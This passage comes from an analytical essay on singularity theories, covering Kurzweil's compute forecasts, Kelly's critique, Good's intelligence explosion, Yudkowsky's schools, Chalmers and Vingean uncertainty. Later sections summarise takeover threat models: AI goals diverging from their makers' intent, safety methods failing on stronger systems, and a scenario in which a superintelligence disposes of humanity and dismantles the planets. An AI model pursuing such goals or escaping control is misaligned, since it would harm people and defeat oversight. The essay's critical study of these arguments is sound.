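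The calculation also requires computing per dollar to double roughly every five months, to go from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years. Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s extended a thousand times higher, to 10^29 for the year's new machines, but even from there computing per dollar would have to double every eight months. The table shows when the singularity would come if it doubled every sixteen months, the pace he reported in 2024, counting from 2032 and keeping spending at a trillion dollars a year.

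| Capacity of a year's new machines | Starting from 10^26 in 2032 | Starting from 10^29 in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| A million times all human brains | 2059 | 2045 |
| A billion times all human brains | 2072 | 2059 |

Ten times as much spending would bring each date forward by a little over four years. Only the easier threshold and the higher starting point together give 2045. Kurzweil has moved towards the easier threshold while keeping the date at 2045. He used to say that people would multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by then, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), but in 2024 he wrote of "many millions-fold".

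### The six epochs

Kurzweil places these dates in a history of the universe that he divides into six epochs. Information takes a new form in each epoch, and the methods of one epoch create the next.

1. In the epoch of physics and chemistry, atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. In the epoch of biology, DNA stores the instructions for building organisms.
3. Animals then evolve brains, which store patterns from the senses.
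4. Humans build technology, which stores and processes information outside the body.
5. Human intelligence merges with its technology.
6. Intelligence spreads from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers.

Kurzweil's singularity begins with the fifth epoch. He wrote in 2024 that humanity was still in the fourth and that a machine passing the Turing test would bring it into the fifth. He described technological evolution as much faster than biological evolution, since the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while computers improve noticeably in a year.

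The sixth epoch, which he calls "The Universe Wakes Up", is the purest example of the open frontier. In it, intelligence first reorganises the matter near Earth so that it computes as efficiently as physics allows. It then expands outward at close to the speed of light, or faster if there is a way around that limit, which Kurzweil admits is highly speculative. A timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche puts the start of this expansion in the 22nd century. Kurzweil accepts that the frontier has a limit, because the universe can hold only a finite amount of computation.

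The sequence works better as a summary of the past than as a forecast. The four epochs that have happened work so differently that it is hard to say what law connects them. Brains evolved without a plan, unlike the machines that engineers design. The spread of intelligence through the universe also requires minds that want to spread.

Kurzweil argues that humans have always wanted to go beyond their limits, and in 2005 he defined humanity as the species that seeks to do so. In November 2026 he told Fortune, in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers". He was talking about merging brains with AI, which he sees as another expansion of the same kind. His account of human history leaves out the many societies that stayed where they were, and we can infer little from it about what minds millions of times larger would want.

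### Kevin Kelly and the singularity that is always near

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, raised four objections to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website, The Technium.

Kelly doubted that superhuman AI would make anyone immortal, because moving a mind out of its body might be impossible and intelligence alone might not overcome death quickly. He also questioned whether people are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant, yet it can't make a mind cleverer than itself. Some minds may be able to imagine another mind but not build one, and others may be able to build only their equals. Such an explosion needs minds whose creations can create something better still, and Kelly saw no proof that human minds are of that kind.

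Kelly's best-known objection is that an exponential curve on an ordinary graph seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge, wherever that edge happens to be. If someone extends the graph by ten years, the stretch that looked vertical becomes nearly flat and a new vertical stretch appears. Kelly argued that the singularity "is always near", because Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that it was about to happen.

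He supported this with one of Kurzweil's own charts, "Countdown to Singularity", which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, which implied that the singularity was already happening.

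Kelly's last objection was that people can't perceive such a transition while living through it. He imagined cavemen around a fire. One announces that they are talking, and the others have no idea what he means. Kelly thought people recognise such changes only afterwards, so life over the next hundred years would seem ordinary.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied to the point about the chimpanzee that humans have a larger cortex and a thumb better suited to handling tools, and that they had already begun to model parts of their own brains. This shows that people are equipped to make the attempt, but Kelly asked whether it would succeed and keep succeeding. Kurzweil didn't address immortality.

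Kurzweil said that Drum's extension of the chart was "utterly invalid", because a straight line can be extended into the future only if the time axis is linear. He was right, since an axis that counts backwards from the present in powers of ten never reaches the present. But the chart has a deeper problem. Life began about four billion years ago, and the next milestone came two billion years later. The personal computer was about thirty years old in 2005, and the next milestone, the World Wide Web, came fourteen years after it. In both cases the gap is about half the time from the earlier milestone to the chart's zero date. If that pattern were real, the milestones would get closer together without limit as they neared the present, which happens in a finite-time singularity but not in exponential growth.

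Either milestones became infinitely frequent around 2005, or the pattern comes from how people choose them. Recent events seem more numerous because people remember them in more detail. Kurzweil tried to rule out his own bias by combining fifteen lists, from sources including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and all of them showed the same acceleration. But modern authors compiled all fifteen, and a list that Franklin made in 1800 would have included events of the 1790s that nobody now counts. Kelly was right about this chart, even though the extension he relied on was wrong.

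Kurzweil conceded that growth is smooth, that an exponential looks the same at every point, and that "the singularity is not a discrete event", but he maintained that the effects of growth differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. The internet's growth from 10 million to 80 million ten years later looks identical on a logarithmic graph, but it changed the world.

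This reply is good because an exponential can overtake something that isn't growing with it. In the example, the number of computers grew while the number of people stayed roughly the same. Kurzweil makes the same point with lily pads that double every few days until they cover a lake. The final week or two matter because the lake's size is fixed. For AI, the corresponding fixed quantity is the capacity of the human brain.

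The concession therefore leaves a period during which machines go from much less capable than people to much more capable. At a doubling every sixteen months, computing takes about eighteen years to go from a hundredth of human capacity to a hundred times it. Like industrialisation, such a period could transform the world without any discontinuity. "Singularity" is a misleading name for it, because nothing becomes infinite or undefined, and passing a threshold doesn't by itself stop anyone from predicting what comes next.

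Kurzweil has not always kept to his concession. In 2005 he wrote that progress was reaching "the knee of the curve", the point at which growth suddenly becomes noticeable, and in 2024 that the world had entered "the sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s. An exponential curve has no knee, and Kelly had predicted that people would keep finding one close to the present.

Kelly's forecast that nobody would notice the change has proved less accurate. By November 2026 *Fortune* was publishing a set of articles titled "Welcome to the Singularity". Kelly still accepts neither extreme, and Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, introduced a conversation with him as an explanation of why he won't believe in heaven or hell.

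### Seeing past the horizon

Kelly had assumed that Kurzweil's metaphor was about infinity, but Kurzweil replied that it referred to "the event horizon surrounding a black hole", beyond which it is difficult to see. Vinge had compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, so the event horizon metaphor is at least as much Kurzweil's as Vinge's, even though people usually associate Kurzweil with endless progress.

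Kurzweil adopted the event horizon metaphor but weakened it, treating the horizon as a limit that more thought could push back. In 2001 he disagreed with people who thought it impossible to look past it. He had found it hard to see beyond the arrival of superhuman machines when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, but after twenty years of thinking about it he felt able to describe a good deal of what would follow. In 2005 he called looking past the horizon "difficult, although not impossible".

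In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil gave two reasons from physics. The first is Hawking radiation, a faint glow that black holes should give off, as Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. Hawking long believed that this radiation carried no information about what had fallen in, but he later changed his mind. Kurzweil took this to mean that there may be ways to retrieve information from inside a black hole. Most physicists now agree that the information gets out, though they still argue about how. It would be of little practical help to anyone outside, because a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take around 10^67 years to evaporate and the information would come out thoroughly scrambled.

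The technological singularity has no obvious counterpart to the radiation. A counterpart would have to start beyond the horizon and reach people on this side, which in history means travelling from the future into the past. Today's AI systems exist on the near side, more like the gas and stars that orbit a black hole. Astronomers can work out the black hole's mass from the motion of the gas and stars, and people can similarly learn something about what is coming by watching AI systems improve.

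Kurzweil's second reason is much better. He argued that people can reason about life after the singularity, just as physicists can calculate what a traveller would experience inside a black hole without having been in one. He did not mention that physicists can do this because they expect general relativity to hold inside the horizon. People likewise need a theory that holds both before and after the singularity. Vinge said that the old models must be discarded, but Kurzweil's argument requires at least one of them to remain valid. He allowed for this by moving the metaphor from the centre of the black hole, where general relativity fails, to its edge.

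Kurzweil's surviving theory is the law of accelerating returns, together with the physics of computation. At best, these predict how much computing there will be, not what the resulting minds will think or want. Kurzweil made predictions about that too. In a dialogue at the end of *The Six Epochs*, he says he expects the new intelligence to have great respect for its biological heritage. George, a machine from 2048, promises reverence, and Molly, a woman from 2004, worries about becoming a "revered pet". Kurzweil argues that keeping biological life would take very few resources, since the whole biosphere makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. If so, powerful minds would give up little by being kind, but this doesn't show that they would be kind.

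He has become more cautious about describing what lies beyond the singularity. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he said of minds multiplied millions of times that it was "very hard to imagine what that will be like". In his 2024 book he said he uses the word "singularity" for "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" at our present level of intelligence, and admitted that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards.

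### Crossing by merging with machines

Kurzweil expects the present level of intelligence to rise. In 2024 he wrote that, as the transition happens, "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". Vinge's friend in robotics, who planned to keep pace with the rise in intelligence, held the same position.

In 2005 Kurzweil imagined billions of tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels, working alongside neurons. The machine part of a person's mind would at least double in power each year while the biological part stayed the same, so the machine part would soon do most of the thinking. In his 2024 version, people in the 2030s would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to artificial neurons in remote computers. The machine part would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part at first, and millions of times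 by 2045.

Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineers build these connections, so the AI has to come first. For some years, people would have no way to keep up with minds beyond their own. Brain implants lag far behind AI, so this gap could be long. Even after the connections arrived, they would have to improve as fast as the best independent machines, or the people using them would fall behind again. Neurons work at a few hundred cycles per second and computers at billions, so a closely connected brain might slow the machine down.

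Some people will not want to merge with machines. Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that unaided humans would be unable to follow machines that improve themselves. In the dialogue, George assures Molly that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would first have to be enhanced. Kurzweil and Vinge therefore agree about unenhanced people but differ over how easily most people could become enhanced.

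It is also unclear whether someone who merged with AI would still be the same person. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes alongside Kurzweil, warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". If all but a millionth of a mind were machine, almost all of its understanding would happen in the part that the original person never had. Kurzweil sees no boundary between the biological and machine parts. He says that people who merge with AI won't be able to tell whether an idea comes from their biological brain, and he counts future machines as human even if nothing in them is biological. Under that definition, anything that crosses the horizon counts as human, so humans are certain to cross it.

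## Yudkowsky's three schools and the intelligence explosion

Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones. I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Yudkowsky started out as a follower of Vinge and for years defined the singularity as the point beyond which prediction fails, but he built his later view on Good's argument.

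### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to a version Good wrote in 1959. Good's 1965 argument has five steps and takes up only three sentences, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
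2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps follow almost entirely from the definition, though a definition can't show that anyone can build such a machine. There is a small gap because Good compared the machine with individual people, while computers are designed by teams. A machine that outdoes every individual engineer might still design computers less well than a company that employs ten thousand of them.

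The argument needs another premise to justify the word "unquestionably." The ability to design one better machine guarantees only one improvement. An explosion also requires each successor to design a better machine in turn, and the improvements must not shrink too quickly. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, an infinite series of them would add up to only twice the first.

People who quote the passage often leave out the proviso about docility, as Gizmodo noted. Good wanted a machine that would explain how to control it, so people would have to rely on its cooperation before they had any way to secure that cooperation. People also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By 1998, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should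 be "extinction".

### A series that adds up to four years

Yudkowsky discovered the idea of the singularity in a library copy of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that one sentence in the book settled how he would spend his life. The sentence described a place where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes "beyond our understanding". In November 1996, at seventeen, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity".

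Its best-known argument starts from the observation that computer speed doubles about every two years. Human engineers do the work, so a doubling takes two years of human thought. Suppose that machines with human ability take over, running on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast and get through the next two years of work in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three. The total is

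2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The machines' speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year, so this is a finite-time singularity. After ten doublings they are about a thousand times faster, and a day and a half remains. After twenty they are a million times faster, and two minutes remain. If the machines upgraded themselves continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, their speed x would follow dx/dt = kx² with k = (ln 2)/2, and it would become infinite after about 2.9 years.

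The infinity depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes r times as much work as the last, it takes r/2 times as much calendar time, and for r below 2 the total is 4/(2 − r) years.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| The same | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 8 years |
| 1.9 times as much | 40 years |
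| Twice as much | Never: speed keeps doubling every two years |
| More than twice as much | Never: each doubling takes longer than the last |

The series also assumes that only thinking takes time. After twenty doublings, the machines would have one minute to design the next chip, manufacture it and start running on it.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) called this the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but objected to it on a mailing list. He doubted that doubling times had shortened in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware. He wouldn't expect hardware to improve twice as fast if that number doubled the next year. Damien Sullivan (1998) added that engineers had never been the "unenhanced minds" of Yudkowsky's essay, because they used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. Kurzweil cites the same loop as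 a cause of acceleration. But if engineers got faster tools at every step and a doubling still took about two years, each doubling probably took more work than the last.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Hanson in less than three hours, writing that the series was an illustration of positive feedback and that its endless continuation was "not justified". He defended the weaker claim that once technology can raise intelligence, its rate of progress depends on how advanced it already is, so past human progress no longer helps predict the pace. He also thought that with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build an intelligence beyond the human level within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

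In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky came closer to his critics. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, and thought it would be very wrong to expect chips to improve ten times as fast. An engineer with a better computer still thinks at human speed. The loop he described in 1996 is stronger because its engineers run on the chips.

The essay's predicted date for human-equivalent computers also changed. It was around 2035 in the version that Hanson quoted and 2021 in a later version, whose opening lines Papworth (2005) copied in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

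### What the young Yudkowsky thought people could know

Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay as an attempt to convey "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. Two weeks later he told the same mailing list that nobody can write about beings smarter than themselves, and that "Vinge can't either". Two days after that, he predicted that the Powers, his name for such beings, "will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

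So Yudkowsky made a sweeping prediction about minds he called incomprehensible, and he thought it followed from logic. He argued that a mind that can question its goals will look for one that needs no further justification, and that such a goal, if it exists, is the same for every mind. The argument is weak because nothing shows that such a goal exists, or that a mind would adopt it after finding it.

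He had a better reason for thinking that people couldn't follow the thoughts themselves. He imagined a step in mental development that would turn everything people now work out piece by piece into a simple element of thought. A mind one step beyond ours would take in all of human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. A human could reproduce its thinking only by simulating it for billions of years.

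Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, defended this against Sullivan, who held that a person with enough paper can follow any computation and therefore understand anything. Yudkowsky replied that carrying out each step is different from understanding the whole, and that a brain with 10^14 synapses can't represent the overall behaviour of a process with 10^18 essential states. In his example, a dog trained to push the symbols around would not understand the computation.

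He also described a second barrier, which applies even to simple facts. People reason about the future by altering the present world, whereas a superintelligence could rebuild everything from scratch. Evolution, ordinary physical objects and competition between individuals shape almost all of human life. If minds no longer depended on any of these, the assumptions based on them would no longer hold.

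He concluded that the "Singularity is beyond our comprehension", but he meant its internal processes, and "not necessarily the external goals". He thought that its outward behaviour might even follow a few simple rules, and that what happened to humanity would depend on the answers to three yes-or-no questions.

- Do superintelligences still need to use matter and energy efficiently?
- Do they consider humans valuable?
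- If they do, would they upgrade humans by force?

If they needed our atoms and didn't value us, "we're dead". If they valued people but wouldn't force them to change, humans could live as they liked until they chose to grow. If they had no use for our atoms and no interest in us, they would probably leave us alone. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. He still knew far more than nothing about what comes after the singularity, because anyone who can list the outcomes and what they depend on can start to argue about how likely each one is.

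By September 1998 Yudkowsky was no longer confident that people would survive. He was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but he now thought ethics might allow them to take humans apart "for spare atoms". He wanted to go ahead anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

In this period Yudkowsky believed, though he later changed his mind, that a superintelligence would almost certainly discard any arbitrary goals its programmers gave it. He thought there was an 85 percent chance that, above some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to override arbitrary ones. On that view, programmers can do little good or harm by choosing an AI's goals, so there is little reason to delay building one.

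He kept Vinge's definition longer than he kept this optimism about survival. In a letter published in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000 and later reposted (Yudkowsky, 2001), he defined the singularity as the arrival of minds more intelligent than humans, together with "the breakdown of our predictions" that this causes. He complained that people had confused this with graphs that go to infinity, and admitted that his own doubling series had contributed.

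### Three schools

Seven years later, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted out the confusion differently in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, dividing the discussion into three positions, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, published the essay on its blog on 30 September (MIRI, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
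|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
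| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that technology has made smarter can use their intelligence to become smarter still | The feedback runs away and quickly produces superintelligence before it hits physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky |

The core claims support each other. If technology accelerates, it will produce minds smarter than ours sooner. Those minds would then speed up technology and improve themselves, and a world they shaped would be stranger than one with better gadgets. The strong claims conflict because each predicts something different once smarter minds arrive. Under the first, progress continues along the existing curves, and people can still use them to forecast dates. Under the second, forecasting becomes impossible. Under the third, progress becomes much faster than the old curves predicted.

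Yudkowsky illustrated the conflict between the schools with a prediction about 2099 based on Moore's law. Suppose a forecaster takes the pace Kurzweil reported in 2024, a doubling of computing per dollar every sixteen months, and extends it from 2026 to 2099. That gives about 55 doublings, so a dollar would buy roughly 3 × 10^16 times as much computing as today. The forecast follows the strong claim of Accelerating Change but contradicts the strong claims of the other two schools. According to the Event Horizon school, the forecaster is trying to outguess minds smarter than any human. The Intelligence Explosion school holds that research would long since have been running at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, so the figure is far too low unless the trend has reached physical limits first.

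These two objections also contradict each other, because if the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know that a forecast is too low. The Event Horizon objection is the weaker one. Yudkowsky illustrated that school with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because only a player as strong as Deep Blue could predict its moves. But a weaker player could still have predicted that it would win. Yudkowsky later used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being able to predict the outcome but not the moves.

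The strong claim of Yudkowsky's own school is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Whether there is an explosion can therefore depend on whether the average is slightly below or slightly above one, and nobody had measured it. If each improvement triggers only 0.9 more, a single improvement leads to ten in total and the process dies out. At 0.99 the total is a hundred. At 1.01 there is no final total, and after a thousand rounds each round brings about 21,000 times as many improvements as the first.

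Yudkowsky had already described this threshold in *Singularity Analysis* as the "Transcend Point". The philosopher Max More doubted that AI would jump quickly from human level to far beyond it. Yudkowsky himself gave the strongest version of this objection, which is that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, and that this level might be a barrier for every kind of mind. He answered that humans have never tried to pass it in the relevant way, because they don't design their own brain circuits. A fixed, much simpler genetic program wires the brain, so the human level is little evidence of where a mind that rewrites itself would stall. This answer removes one reason to expect a barrier, but it doesn't show that intelligence would run away.

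### How well the labels fit

Yudkowsky's scheme works better for classifying claims than people. In 1993, Vinge drew on all three schools by combining Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with dates based on hardware trends and the claim that the old models would fail. Yudkowsky's label for him covers only the last of these claims.

The strong claim of the Event Horizon school fits only Vinge's most extreme remarks. In September 1998 Hanson reported that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Vinge had offered "qualitatively less understandable" instead, although he still felt drawn to the stronger claim. Yudkowsky's wording also covers only predicting what a superhuman mind will do, whereas Vinge doubted that people could understand it even afterwards.

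Kurzweil fits his label better, since he dates both human-level AI and the singularity by the same smooth growth. The Intelligence Explosion school would find the sixteen-year gap between them the oddest part of his forecast, because machines able to do the research should have sped up progress beyond his curve long before the gap ended. But Kurzweil also uses the event-horizon metaphor, which would surprise a reader who knew him only from Yudkowsky's table.

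Yudkowsky was careless about the history. He wrote that Vinge coined the word, though Vinge had credited von Neumann. He also listed himself only under the Intelligence Explosion, without mentioning that he had defended the Event Horizon definition in print in 2000. The essay is most useful as a test of arguments. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest. Yudkowsky rejected this definition, complaining that nothing followed from it and that a school of thought needs premises that lead to a conclusion.

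### Nine definitions and two explosions

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine definitions of the singularity in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2010). Three correspond to Yudkowsky's schools. Sandberg agreed that these were the main groups and noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn a similar division in 1998. The other six are technology that improves itself, the emergence of superintelligence by any route, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the point where growth begins to slow, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, found plausible.

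Sandberg's longer list separates superintelligence from the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky had combined. Superintelligence could emerge without an explosion if human researchers improved AI step by step for decades. Sandberg also allowed that rapid change could produce a prediction horizon without superhuman minds. That makes the horizon easier to reach and much less permanent, since people could catch up if change slowed.

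The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), distinguished a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones, from an intelligence explosion, in which more intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers quoted Yudkowsky's doubling series as a short statement of the speed explosion, and traced the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

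By this distinction, "Staring into the Singularity" opened with the wrong argument for its conclusion. The series yields machines that think like people at enormous speed, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, but the essay was about minds that people can't comprehend. Chalmers showed how the two explosions might combine. Suppose that in two years of its own time a machine can build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and that this can go on forever. Infinitely many generations would then appear within four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence would grow without limit. By the twentieth generation the machines would be a million times faster but less than seven times as intelligent, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale. Chalmers added that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere.

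Chalmers also supplied the premise that Good had left out, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, each machine can design a successor that improves on it by at least the same proportion as it improved on its own predecessor. The first step beyond human level needs more than this thesis. LessWrong notes that Chalmers based that step on an "extensibility method", a way of building AI that people can keep improving. Copying a human brain perfectly might not qualify, because it could give a machine human intelligence without showing anyone how to improve it.

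Chalmers was cautious about timing and spoke of centuries where others spoke of decades. He also made exceptions for disaster, deliberate prevention and lack of motivation. His argument doesn't depend on whether people can foresee what the machines will do, so his version of the singularity doesn't involve an event horizon.

More recent work divides the intelligence explosion by what the machines have to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs more chip factories as well. Software improvements involve the shortest delays and new factories the longest. Yudkowsky's 1996 series was about hardware, so it would face the longer delays.

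### An expansion without people

Yudkowsky eventually gave up the word "singularity". On his website he tells readers to "forget the word" because it has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and adds that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. He prefers Good's term, "intelligence explosion", and treats his own writings from 2002 and earlier as obsolete.

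Yudkowsky also became more careful about the strength of the feedback. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated it as a question of returns on investment, asking how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called this an open problem.

Yudkowsky's view of the result became much more definite. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. On the two questions from 1998, Yudkowsky now thinks that the machines will have a use for our atoms and that they won't value us.

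He could answer them because he had dropped the idea that intelligent minds converge on the right goals. If a mind keeps whatever goals it was made with, the outcome depends on how people make it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers grow a modern AI more than they design it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar provided energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that provide none. An AI's goals could likewise diverge from its makers' intentions once it had enough power to pursue those goals in new ways.

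The second half of the argument is that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. People need some of that matter, and they might build a rival superintelligence. A machine indifferent to people would therefore have reasons to get rid of them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would do this, and they distinguish such "hard calls" from the "easy call" of who would win.

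The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that nobody can guarantee a machine's goals to the claim that those goals will almost certainly be fatal. Training uses human writing and human judgments, which could push a system towards caring about people. Its goals are therefore not picked at random, even if far more possible goals would exclude humans than include them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that getting close to the right goals isn't enough, since the best possible world by a slightly wrong standard may still have no people in it. That is a good reason not to rely on luck, but it doesn't justify near-certainty, because a machine that cared even a little about existing people could keep them alive with a tiny share of its resources.

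This forecast doesn't strictly depend on an intelligence explosion. If human engineers reached superintelligence one improvement at a time, its goals would be just as hard to set. An explosion would make matters worse by leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument keeps part of Vinge's idea of a horizon but applies it to engineers instead of forecasters. They hold that safety methods that work on an AI too weak to take over may fail on one that is strong enough, and that nobody can run the decisive test in advance and survive a failure. They are confident about the outcome partly because they think experience with the weaker AI is a poor guide to the stronger one.

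Their book also describes an open frontier. In its scenario, a superintelligence takes apart the Earth and the other planets to build factories, computers and probes. No humans are left by the time the probes set out for other stars and galaxies.

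## Does greater intelligence make the future unpredictable?

Yudkowsky and Soares predict what a superintelligence would do with the planets. If the Event Horizon school's strong claim is right, nobody can know such a thing. Vinge concluded in 1993 that human models would fail once strongly superhuman minds appeared, and the strong claim turns that conclusion into a four-step argument.

1. Once superhuman minds exist, their choices will shape the future.
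2. Nobody can predict a mind's choices without being at least as capable as that mind.
3. Humans will be less capable than these minds.
4. Humans can therefore predict nothing about the future after such minds appear.

The premises imply only that humans can't predict the choices of superhuman minds. To conclude that humans can predict nothing, the argument must also assume that those choices determine everything people might want to forecast, and that nobody can predict the result of a choice without predicting the choice itself. Chess is a counterexample to the second assumption, because a novice can predict that a grandmaster will beat them without predicting the grandmaster's moves.

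### Predicting the winner without the moves

Only an equally strong player could predict Deep Blue's moves, so its programmers had to give up knowing what it would play. Yudkowsky calls this Vinge's Principle, and to this extent it supports the Event Horizon school. But the programmers still knew that Deep Blue would try to win. According to LessWrong's article *Vingean uncertainty*, the less confident people become about a sufficiently intelligent program's exact actions, the more confident they become about the final outcome.

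The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to rank players, puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 1/10, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, it is 1/100, and E is about 0.99. Over a hundred games, a player who trails by 400 rating points should expect to score about nine points, and one who trails by 800 should expect to score about one. A spectator who barely knows the rules can make this forecast from the ratings, even though she could not predict any of the master's moves.

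However, ratings come from records of earlier games, and nobody will have such a record for the first superhuman mind, except on tasks where people have tested it. The formula shows that people can forecast an outcome without forecasting the moves, but not that a particular mind will succeed at a particular task.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a player called RandomBlue shows how the two forecasts can differ. Suppose a spectator gives each of Deep Blue's twenty legal moves a probability of 5 percent, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If two of the twenty moves in every position look like blunders to her, RandomBlue has a 98.5 percent chance of playing at least one of them within forty moves. Deep Blue plays such a move only if its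 calculations favour it, so when it does, she should usually conclude that she had misjudged the position.

The principle fails in very simple games. People already know perfect play in noughts and crosses, so no mind can surprise them by playing it better. Chess is far more complex, but its rules still give a complete list of legal moves. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) observed that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't upset the board. No such list exists for the real world, where a superhuman mind might use methods that people don't know are possible. People should therefore be wary of predicting that a superhuman mind will fail just because they can't see how it would succeed.

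Vinge's Principle would also apply to the machines. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a mind designing a more capable successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Each generation in an intelligence explosion would have to reason about the next one's goals and methods, much as Deep Blue's programmers did with their chess program.

### When nobody knows the goal

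The forecast about Deep Blue depends on knowing its goal. Suppose a player is rated 800 points above his opponent, and a spectator thinks he is equally likely to be trying to win or to have been bribed to lose. He would score about 0.99 if he tried to win and about 0 if he tried to lose, since losing on purpose is easy. The spectator should therefore expect a score of about 0.5, the same as for two equal players. She can infer from the rating gap that he will probably get the result he wants, but not which result that is.

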